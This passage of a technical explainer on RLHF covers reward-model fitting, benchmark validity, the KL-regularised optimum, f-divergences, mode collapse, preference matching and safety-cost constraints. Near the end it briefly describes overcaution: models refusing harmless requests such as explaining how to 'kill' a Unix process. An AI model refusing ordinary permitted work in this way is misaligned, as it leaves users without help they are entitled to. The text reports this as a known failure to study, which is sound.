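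The comparisons provide no reliable information about responses unlike the ones people saw. Suppose a fourth response, D, never appears in the dataset. Its reward appears nowhere in the loss, so every value fits the data equally well. The network will still output a number for D, based on what D has in common with responses in the dataset. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that when a reward is learned in one environment and used in another with very different reachable states, it depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning method. Preference training changes the policy's responses, so the reward model will eventually score text that differs from its training data.

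### Unanimous labels and runaway gaps

If all ten people choose C over A, the odds are 10 to 0 and their logarithm is infinite. The loss for this pair keeps falling as the gap grows, from about 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, so no finite gap minimises it. This is normal in preference data, because a pair with a single label is always unanimous.

In practice, the gaps stay finite because similar pairs may have opposite labels and training stops before the gaps grow very large. The *RLHF Book* describes a single pass over the data as the most common practice. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained a range of reward models and found that a second pass sometimes helped. Eight of the eighteen best models they list were trained on the data twice.

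Very large gaps weaken the divergence penalty. At β = 1, a gap of 10 multiplies the odds of C against A by about 22,000 in the KL-regularised optimum, so even a response the reference model almost never gives can become the usual one. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a loss by Azar and colleagues for training a policy directly on comparisons. This loss avoids the problem by penalising the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target, so even a unanimous pair has a finite best gap.

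A penalty on the size of its scores can protect a reward model in the same way. Suppose we add $\eta\,(r_c^2 + r_r^2)$ to each pair's loss, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses and $\eta = 0.01$. If every comparison of a pair favours the same response, the loss is lowest when the two rewards differ by about 3.4, which gives that response a predicted chance of about 97% of being chosen.

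Centring fixes the free constant with a similar term, $\eta\,(r_c + r_r)^2$. This term depends on the sum of the rewards, so it leaves the gaps between them unchanged. If each pair were compared equally often, it would turn rewards of 0, 1 and 2 into −1, 0 and 1. Ouyang and colleagues instead centred InstructGPT's reward model after training, shifting its rewards by a constant so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. Neither method stops the gap between two responses from growing when every comparison favours the same one.

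To handle responses that the data hardly constrain, developers train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. The models' rewards for A, B and C should be roughly the same after centring, because the comparisons determine the gaps between them, but their rewards for D may differ. Suppose three models each give A, B and C centred rewards of −1, 0 and 1, but give D rewards of 4, 0 and −1 respectively. D's average reward of 1 ties it with C, while its lowest reward of −1 ties it with A. A cautious developer can use the lowest reward, or subtract a multiple of the spread from the average. The rewards have to be centred first, because otherwise they could differ between models simply because the models have different constants.

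Unlike the penalties, which change the loss, an ensemble adjusts only the trained models' scores. It also does not protect against a mistake that all its members share. If longer answers won throughout the data, every model may have learned to reward length, and their agreement would be misleading.

### Rankings and strength of preference

When people rank several responses, the Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices. They pick the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking C, B, A in the running example is

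$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49.$$

With only two responses, there is a single choice and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The *RLHF Book* mentions Starling, an early pair of open models, as an example of training with this loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices.

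InstructGPT's developers broke each human ranking of responses to a prompt into pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, because pairs from the same ranking share responses. They therefore put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training batch and averaged the loss over them, so that a ranking of nine responses counted no more than a ranking of four.

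A margin term accounts for how strongly people preferred a response. Meta's Llama 2 replaced the loss for each pair with $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$, where $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. If the chosen response had a rating of 5 and the rejected one a rating of 2, the margin could be 3. At a gap of 2, the gradient for this pair is then 0.73, compared with 0.12 without the margin, so training pushes harder to widen the gap. However, the gaps no longer correspond to choice rates. With a fixed margin of 1, a pair that people decide 73% to 27% ends up with a gap of about 1.65 instead of 1. A margin also doesn't limit the gap of a unanimous pair. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because the improvements had diminished with scale.

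Ratings are also an unreliable source of margins, because people use rating scales differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, 2025) suggest asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. The reward gap for the weaker preference then serves as the margin for the stronger one. They tested this with DPO, where the policy supplies the reward, and took the strength judgements from existing UltraFeedback scores.

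The results depended on how they selected the preferences to compare. When every pair appeared equally often as the stronger preference, accuracy on held-out comparisons was about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline. When they selected at random, strong preferences appeared more often as the stronger one, and the model had lower accuracy but generated better text. The more accurate model had improved on weak preferences partly by doing worse on strong ones. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show this trade-off because it counts a nearly tied pair as much as an obvious one.

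### How well test scores predict the trained policy

The usual test of a reward model is how often it gives the preferred response the highest score. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a common set of comparisons for this test, covering chat, reasoning and safety. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes several later benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect subtle changes in content and resist the influence of style.

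Malik and colleagues made the task harder by using one right answer among four, so that guessing scores 25%, and by taking most of their 1,865 prompts from previously unused human conversations. Leading models from the first RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on this version. The best reward model in their 2025 results scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. One of the six domains, called Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, by a margin wider than the gaps among the correct answers. Few other tests take the size of the gaps into account.

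Malik and colleagues then tested whether their benchmark predicts how well reward models work in practice. They began with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses and the reward model selects one. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 responses, benchmark score and performance on other tasks had a correlation of 0.87. The relationship was much weaker in 17 runs with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy on the reward. Reward models with low scores tended to produce poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, because they were built from a different model than the one the policy started from.

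Other experiments also found that a reward model's benchmark score does not reliably predict how good the policy trained with it will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that larger reward models produced better policies, but models with higher RewardBench scores did not always do so. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made the policy's answers longer, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their judgements and had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. A policy kept improving when trained on the first model's judgements, but the same policy collapsed when trained on the second's, even though its reward kept rising.

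Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 for A, B and C have the same perfect accuracy as 0, 1 and 2, but at β = 1 they leave the KL-regularised optimum almost identical to the reference model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) adds that some ranking errors do more damage than others. Reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average, and it raises common ones faster than rare ones. An error therefore has little effect if the response scores below the average or the policy almost never writes it.

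Some errors in the reward even help. In one of their simulations, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre but more common one had 0.8, and all the others had −1. When trained on the true rewards, the policy first settled on the mediocre response and stalled there. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

They used these findings to design a looser measure of accuracy, which does not count a misranking as an error if the rejected responses all score below the policy's average. They tested it by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The "true" reward was the output of another reward model, although the researchers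 saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the answers.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for the preferences of individual users, claims to correlate significantly better than other benchmarks with both best-of-N and PPO results. Confirmation by an independent team, and on policies it didn't test, would be useful. The experiments so far suggest that a low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model will train a good policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of using the finished reward model directly.

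## The penalty for moving away from the reference model

Even with a perfectly accurate reward model, developers would have to decide how far the policy should move towards high-scoring responses. With the KL penalty, they make this decision by choosing β. For any reward, reference model and positive β, exactly one policy has the lowest loss, and a short calculation gives its formula.

### Deriving the optimum

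Take a single prompt, with no costs or further regularisers. Minimising the loss is then the same as maximising

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where the probabilities $\pi(y)$ must sum to 1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. We add $\lambda\,(1 - \sum_y \pi(y))$ to $J$ and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

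$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \frac{\lambda + \beta}{\beta}.$$

The last term is the same for every response, so after exponentiating it becomes a constant factor. That factor must make the probabilities sum to 1, which leaves

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

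Because $J$ is strictly concave, it has a single peak and no other policy does as well.

A second proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out briefly, rewrites the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, every policy falls short of the best possible value by β times its divergence from $\pi^*$. Training on reward minus a KL penalty therefore amounts to moving the policy towards $\pi^*$, often called the target distribution.

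In the running example, the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the weights are 0.6, $0.3e \approx 0.82$ and $0.1e^2 \approx 0.74$. They sum to 2.15, and dividing by this sum gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The same calculation at other values of β gives:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
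| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

As β grows without limit, every factor $e^{r/\beta}$ approaches 1 and the optimum approaches the reference model. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to C and the divergence approaches 2.30, the same as for the earlier "always C" policy. If several responses tied for the highest reward, they would share the probability in their reference proportions. A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

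Between these limits, the most likely answer changes with β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two responses are equally likely when the difference in their rewards equals β times the difference in their reference log-probabilities. In the example, A is the most likely answer when β is above 1.44, B when β is between 0.91 and 1.44, and C when β is below 0.91. These thresholds depend on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value such as 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the reward gaps are.

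### The reference model as a prior

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence from the reward, and the optimum as the posterior.

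In the example, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 6. At β = 1, the evidence from the reward multiplies these odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, giving posterior odds of about 1.2 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 7.4 is also the odds that a person prefers C to A. At β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4 squared, as if two independent pieces of equally strong evidence had favoured C. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes β as setting how much the reward counts as evidence. The update is modest when the penalty is strong, and using a very weak penalty amounts to taking the reward as absolute truth.

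Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty exists. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This collapsed policy is the correct solution to the problem as stated, so neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent it. They cite cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made the output less fluent and less varied. On their account, the penalty helps define what the model should become.

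Defining the target and reaching it are then separate problems. A developer may choose a target that doesn't express what people want, or training may fail to get close to a good one. We can also sample from the target without training. Suppose β = 1 and we sample from the reference model, keeping A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always. The answers we keep follow the target distribution exactly, with probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, but we throw away 71% of the samples. With long responses and large reward gaps, we would throw away too many samples for this to be practical, so developers train a network to produce the target distribution directly.

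In a 2026 restatement, Fan calls the optimum a Gibbs posterior, meaning a prior reweighted by an exponentiated score. The term is more careful than "Bayesian posterior", because $e^{r/\beta}$ need not be the probability of any observation. Fan applies the same two steps, building a posterior and then approximating it, to instruction tuning and to learning from examples in a prompt. One way to approximate the posterior is to sample responses from the reference model and run instruction tuning on them, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3, a family of open models, methods with equally fine-grained learning signals made nearly identical updates when the samples covered the target well, but their updates diverged when coverage was poor. At β = 0.1 in the example, nearly all the weight falls on the one sample in ten that is C.

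Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and does not explain why Bai and others observed reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula suggests a partial explanation. In the table above, the optimum's gain over the reference model's expected reward of 0.5 is close to the square root of its divergence. The gain is 0.56 at a divergence of 0.30 and 1.09 at a divergence of 1.06. But a policy partway through training need not be the optimum for any β, so the formula can't fully explain the observation.

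A more basic objection is that a model should perhaps give the best answer every time. If a question has one correct answer, a user seems to gain nothing from occasional wrong ones. If the task is to write ten different stories, variety could be part of the reward. Korbak and colleagues partly concede this for tasks such as translation and summarisation, but reply that a full distribution also lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. The case for the prior seems strongest when the reward is unreliable, since ordinary text already reflects much of what people find sensible.

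### Reverse and forward divergence

The reverse KL averages over the trained policy's own responses, so it takes little account of answers that the policy has stopped giving. Suppose the reference model answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the trained policy never answers C and keeps A and B in the same two-to-one proportion, its reverse KL from the reference model is only $\log(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$. Its forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses, is infinite.

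Instruction tuning minimises a forward KL, with the distribution of example answers in place of the reference model. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that this loss grows without limit as the model's probability for any group of answers in the data goes to zero. Textbooks therefore call the forward KL "mode covering" and the reverse KL "mode seeking", where a mode is a cluster of likely responses.

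GX-Chen and colleagues argue that these labels mislead people about preference training. The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. The curve can't match both, so minimising the forward KL spreads it across them, while minimising the reverse KL places it over one. A model flexible enough to represent both peaks ends up with the same distribution either way, because each divergence is zero only when the model matches the target.

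Replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL in the penalty, on the other hand, changes the target itself. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the new optimum as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For A, B and C, the two penalties give:

| Penalty | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
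| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

At β = 1, the forward penalty concentrates more probability on the best answer than the reverse penalty does. At β = 0.1, the forward penalty leaves A and B with a small but noticeable share. A response's probability falls exponentially with its reward gap divided by β under the reverse penalty, but falls more slowly under the forward penalty, in proportion to β divided by the gap.

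Experiments do not clearly favour one direction. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties when training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, and the reverse KL worked better. The paper suggests that the forward KL kept the model's answers more random than is useful for mathematical reasoning. That reason may not apply to open-ended writing.

The direction of the KL divergence may also affect what a model forgets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the preprint of Lambert's book, reports an explanation by Chen and others for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than instruction tuning, even though one might expect the forward KL of instruction tuning to preserve old knowledge better. In their explanation, fitting new example answers can pull probability away from an old cluster of responses to cover the new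 one. Reinforcement learning can move a cluster that the policy already samples towards higher reward and leave the old one unchanged.

### Other measures of divergence

The two KL divergences belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. If the reference model gives every response some probability, we can write a member of the family as

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right),$$

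where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the reverse KL and $f(t) = -\log t$ the forward KL. Repeating the earlier derivation with a smooth $f$ gives the condition

$$f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right) = \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}$$

for every response that keeps some probability. The choice of $f$ thus determines how a difference in reward becomes a difference in probability. The reverse KL makes this relationship exponential.

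Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Under this measure, each unit of probability moved to the best response gains the difference in reward and adds β to the penalty. At β = 1.5, moving A's share to C is worthwhile because C's reward is 2 higher, but moving B's share is not, because C's reward is only 1 higher. The optimal probabilities of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0.3 and 0.7. Every response other than the best either keeps its reference probability or loses all of it.

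Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) used the family differently in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. They fixed a target distribution and varied the divergence that training minimises to reach it. In theory, the choice of divergence shouldn't matter if the model can represent the target exactly, but the model may not be able to, and some divergences give training a noisier signal.

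Their method, f-DPG, samples responses from the current policy and gives each a pseudo-reward that depends on how its target probability $p$ compares with its current probability $\pi$. For two extreme cases the pseudo-rewards are as follows, leaving out constants that don't affect training:

| Divergence from the target | Response 1,000 times too rare | Response 1,000 times too common |
|---|---|---|
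| Forward KL | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Reverse KL | 6.9 | −6.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 6.2 | −0.7 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The forward KL gives a very large pseudo-reward to a response that the policy rarely produces, so a single such sample can dominate an update. The reverse KL strongly penalises responses that the policy produces too often, which can drive the policy away from regions of the target. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, and its pseudo-rewards are more moderate in both directions.

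Most of the experiments used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. In one, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's estimated probability that a text was positive, with β = 0.1. The target therefore multiplied each text's original probability by the classifier's estimate to the tenth power, so a text rated 90% positive had a weight of 0.35 and one rated 50% positive had a weight of 0.001. Minimising the reverse KL produced the most positive texts but with little variety, and it did not reduce the other divergences from the target. The other three methods reduced all four divergences, and Jensen-Shannon performed best overall.

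In another task, the model had to include a given word. The words ranged from "amazing", with an original frequency of about 1 in 1,000, to "Wikileaks", at about 8 in a million. Training on the forward KL gave the worst results, even as measured by the forward KL, probably because its signal was so noisy. The reverse KL was unusable for the strict version of this task, where the target gives texts without the word a probability of zero. This makes the divergence infinite as long as the model might produce such a text.

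Go and colleagues also tried targets that no reward for a single response can express, such as an even balance of men and women across many biographies. Korbak's thesis therefore treats RLHF as a special case of matching a target distribution. One experiment aimed to make GPT-2 write equally favourably about Muslims and Christians. Before training, a classifier scored its texts about Muslims at 0.385 and those about Christians at 0.568, a ratio of 0.68. Training raised the ratio to 0.80 on average, well short of equality.

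The ranking of the methods on the sentiment task stayed the same for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Models of that size are small by current standards, and the authors' expectation that the ranking will hold for much larger ones needs testing.

### Does the penalty preserve variety?

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this view as a formal result: if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the optimum, and the policy therefore cannot collapse onto a few responses. GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) disagree. They argue that with commonly used settings, the optimum itself has little variety, so even perfect training would produce a collapse.

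Both sides start from the same formula, and much of their disagreement is about what counts as a collapse. At β = 0.1, answer A keeps a positive probability, but a user would have to ask about 80 million times to expect to see it once. GX-Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard, that all high-reward responses should have a high probability.

They identify two reasons why the optimum often fails this standard. First, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common value, the better response becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Second, responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. If B and C both had a reward of 2, B would remain three times as likely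 as C at every β. This matters for mathematics and code, where every correct answer typically scores 1, because lowering β never makes an unusual correct solution more likely relative to a familiar one.

The first reason seems to follow from arithmetic alone when β is that small. The second is less clearly a fault, since a Bayesian would want the penalty to preserve the reference model's proportions among equally good answers. Whether it amounts to a collapse depends on how unevenly the reference model spread its probability among those answers.

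GX-Chen and colleagues tested the argument by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. They tried several values of β and several random starting points. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, mostly 1, which the original model favoured. The runs that settled on 2 are hard to explain by the optimum alone, since it would have kept 1 more likely, so the training process must also have contributed to the collapse.

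Other researchers blame the loss of variety on the direction of the divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often makes a model's first attempt more accurate but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. They argue that researchers have overlooked other f-divergences as a remedy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the reverse KL, which reinforces the first good solution that training finds. It proposes an approximation to the forward KL instead. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that neither direction will help if the target distribution has only one peak.

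One of Go and colleagues' tests suggests how both explanations could be partly right. They gave the policy the same architecture as the target, so it could in principle match the target exactly. Minimising the reverse KL still caused a sharp early drop in variety, but the policy later recovered and covered the rest of the distribution. If training had stopped early, the policy would have appeared to have collapsed, even though the target was varied.

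*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the policy's own probability of that outcome, which makes the probability of each outcome proportional to its reward. For A, B and C, this would give probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 without any KL penalty. But rewards learned from comparisons are known only up to an added constant, and adding 5 to each reward would change these probabilities to 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39. The method therefore suits checkable tasks, where a reward of zero has a definite meaning, better than human preferences.

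GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards so that the optimum gives all good responses equal probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes every response above a chosen threshold and selects the one that the reference model finds most likely, the anchor $z$. Every other good response $y$ then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

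Suppose B and C count as good and β is 0.1. B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while C's reward drops from 2 to 1.11. The optimum gives each of them a probability of about 0.5, whereas the original rewards gave C nearly all of it. The optimum therefore no longer reflects how much better C is than B, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal.

On number generation, MARA kept both answers in many runs. The team also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on real user prompts and scored its answers to a separate set of creative questions. RLOO in the table is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

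| Model | Score from a second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

Wording clearly became more varied, but variety of meaning stayed below that of the untrained model. The differences in the number of distinct answers are not much larger than their standard errors of about 0.25. Giving every good string of text equal probability evidently does not guarantee a wider range of ideas.

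### Matching the proportions of people's preferences

A varied model can still misrepresent what people prefer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that on matters of taste or opinion a model's answers should follow the proportions in which people favour them. They define a preference-matching policy as one that gives each response its share of the total Bradley-Terry strength:

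$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}.$$

This gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, whereas the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1 gives them 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The difference comes entirely from the reference model, which favours A. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward represents people's preferences perfectly. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove it.

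A small β introduces a different distortion by exaggerating slight differences in preference. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, and the reference model gives both equally often. The reward gap is $\log(0.51/0.49) \approx 0.04$. At β = 1, the optimal policy reproduces the split. At β = 0.01, it gives the majority's answer 98% of the time, and at β = 0.001 the minority's answer practically disappears. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. Stopping training early can reduce the effect, but the optimal policy is still biased.

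To find a penalty without this bias, they look for a function $R$ of a response's own probability that, when added to the reward, makes the matching policy optimal. The condition for an optimum is

$$r(y) + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) + \lambda = 0.$$

At the matching policy, $r(y)$ equals $\log \pi(y)$ plus a constant, so $R + \pi R'$ must equal $-\log \pi$ plus a constant. The left-hand side is the derivative of $\pi R$. Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ gives

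$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi},$$

where the constants have no effect on which policy is best. The remaining term, averaged over the policy's responses, is its entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The result is equivalent to an ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that finds every possible text equally likely.

That last property caused problems in practice. The team used perplexity, which is low when text is predictable, to check whether the models still wrote natural language. OPT-1.3B, a small open model, had a perplexity of about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,344 after training with the matching term. For the larger Llama-2-7B, the figures were 5.5 and 7.2.

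Xiao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the number of meaningless texts. If a million strings of gibberish each had a reward of −5, their combined weight would be about 6,700, compared with 11 for A, B and C together. The matching policy would produce gibberish 99.8% of the time, even though people would almost never choose any one of those strings over a real answer. A normal reference model prevents this by making such strings extremely unlikely.

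The revised version applies the matching term only to meaningful responses and replaces $-\log \pi$ with $-\log(\pi/\varepsilon)$ for the rest, where $\varepsilon$ is very small. This multiplies the weight of each meaningless response by $\varepsilon$ and leaves the proportions among meaningful responses unchanged. In effect, it restores a reference model that gives all meaningful responses equal weight.

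The team measured success by the KL divergence between the trained policy and the preferences that the reward model implies. For Llama-2-7B, it fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 under the new method, and for OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. Since the method aims to reduce this divergence, the improvement shows that it can be optimised in practice, but not that the answers match the proportions of opinion among actual people. Testing that would require surveying them.

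Matching also depends on how many ways an opinion can be phrased. If B had ten equally good wordings, each would have B's weight, and together they would be about 3.7 times as likely as C, even though people prefer C. On factual questions, a matching model would reproduce annotators' mistakes. If 16% of annotators chose a wrong answer, the model would give that answer 16% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore require matching only for prompts without a single correct answer, so a developer who uses it has to decide which prompts those are.

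## Costs, constraints and additional loss terms

So far, a single reward has represented everything people want from a response. This is hard to maintain once safety matters, because the most helpful answer is sometimes not the safest. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer follows the request better, but a refusal is safer. An annotator who can record only one preference has to decide how much weight to give each quality, and not all annotators will weigh them the same way.

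### The exchange rate in a weighted sum

Dai and colleagues compared two ways of labelling the same kind of responses. When crowdworkers gave one overall preference, they agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% and 66.53% of the time, respectively.

A developer who trains one reward on mixed data still chooses a weight, implicitly, through the proportions of the data. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) cites early work by Bai and others that used three parts helpfulness data to one part harmlessness data, and treats this ratio as a weight. If harm has a separate score $c$, the developer sets the weight $\nu$ explicitly, and the policy maximises $r - \nu c$ minus the KL penalty.

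Suppose that C, the answer people like best, is harmful. It has a cost of 1, while A and B cost nothing. The probability of C in the KL-regularised optimum is then:

| Weight ν | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | over 99.9% |
| 0.74 | 20% | 82% |
| 1 | 16% | 25% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.0015% |

The weight sets how much extra reward is needed to offset one unit of harm. The amount of harm that results also depends on β, the scale of the reward and the reference model, so a weight that worked in one training run may fail in the next. Dhillon and colleagues describe the usual remedy as trial and error: train, check whether the model meets some minimum standard, adjust the weights and train again. If the balance is too cautious, the model may refuse harmless requests. Dhillon and colleagues mention models that refused to explain how to "kill" a process in Unix, which only means stopping a program.

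### A limit on expected cost

The alternative is to state the acceptable amount of harm and let the weight follow from it. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the limit. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ turns this into a problem without a constraint, by subtracting $\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)$ from the objective. For any fixed λ the best policy has the familiar form, with $r - \lambda c$ in place of the reward:

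$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y) - \lambda c(y))/\beta}.$$

Let the limit be 0.2 and β = 1. The weights of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.82 and $0.74\,e^{-\lambda}$. For C to have a probability of 0.2, its weight must be a quarter of the combined weight of A and B, or about 0.35. This gives λ ≈ 0.74 and a policy of about 0.34, 0.46 and 0.20. The ratio of A to B is unchanged, and the expected reward falls from 1.06 to 0.86.

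The multiplier also gives the rate at which the best attainable objective rises as the limit is loosened. Loosening the limit from 0.20 to 0.21 would raise the objective by about 0.0074, which is 0.74 times the change. If the limit were 0.4, the unconstrained policy would satisfy it and the multiplier would be zero, whereas a fixed weight would still penalise C.

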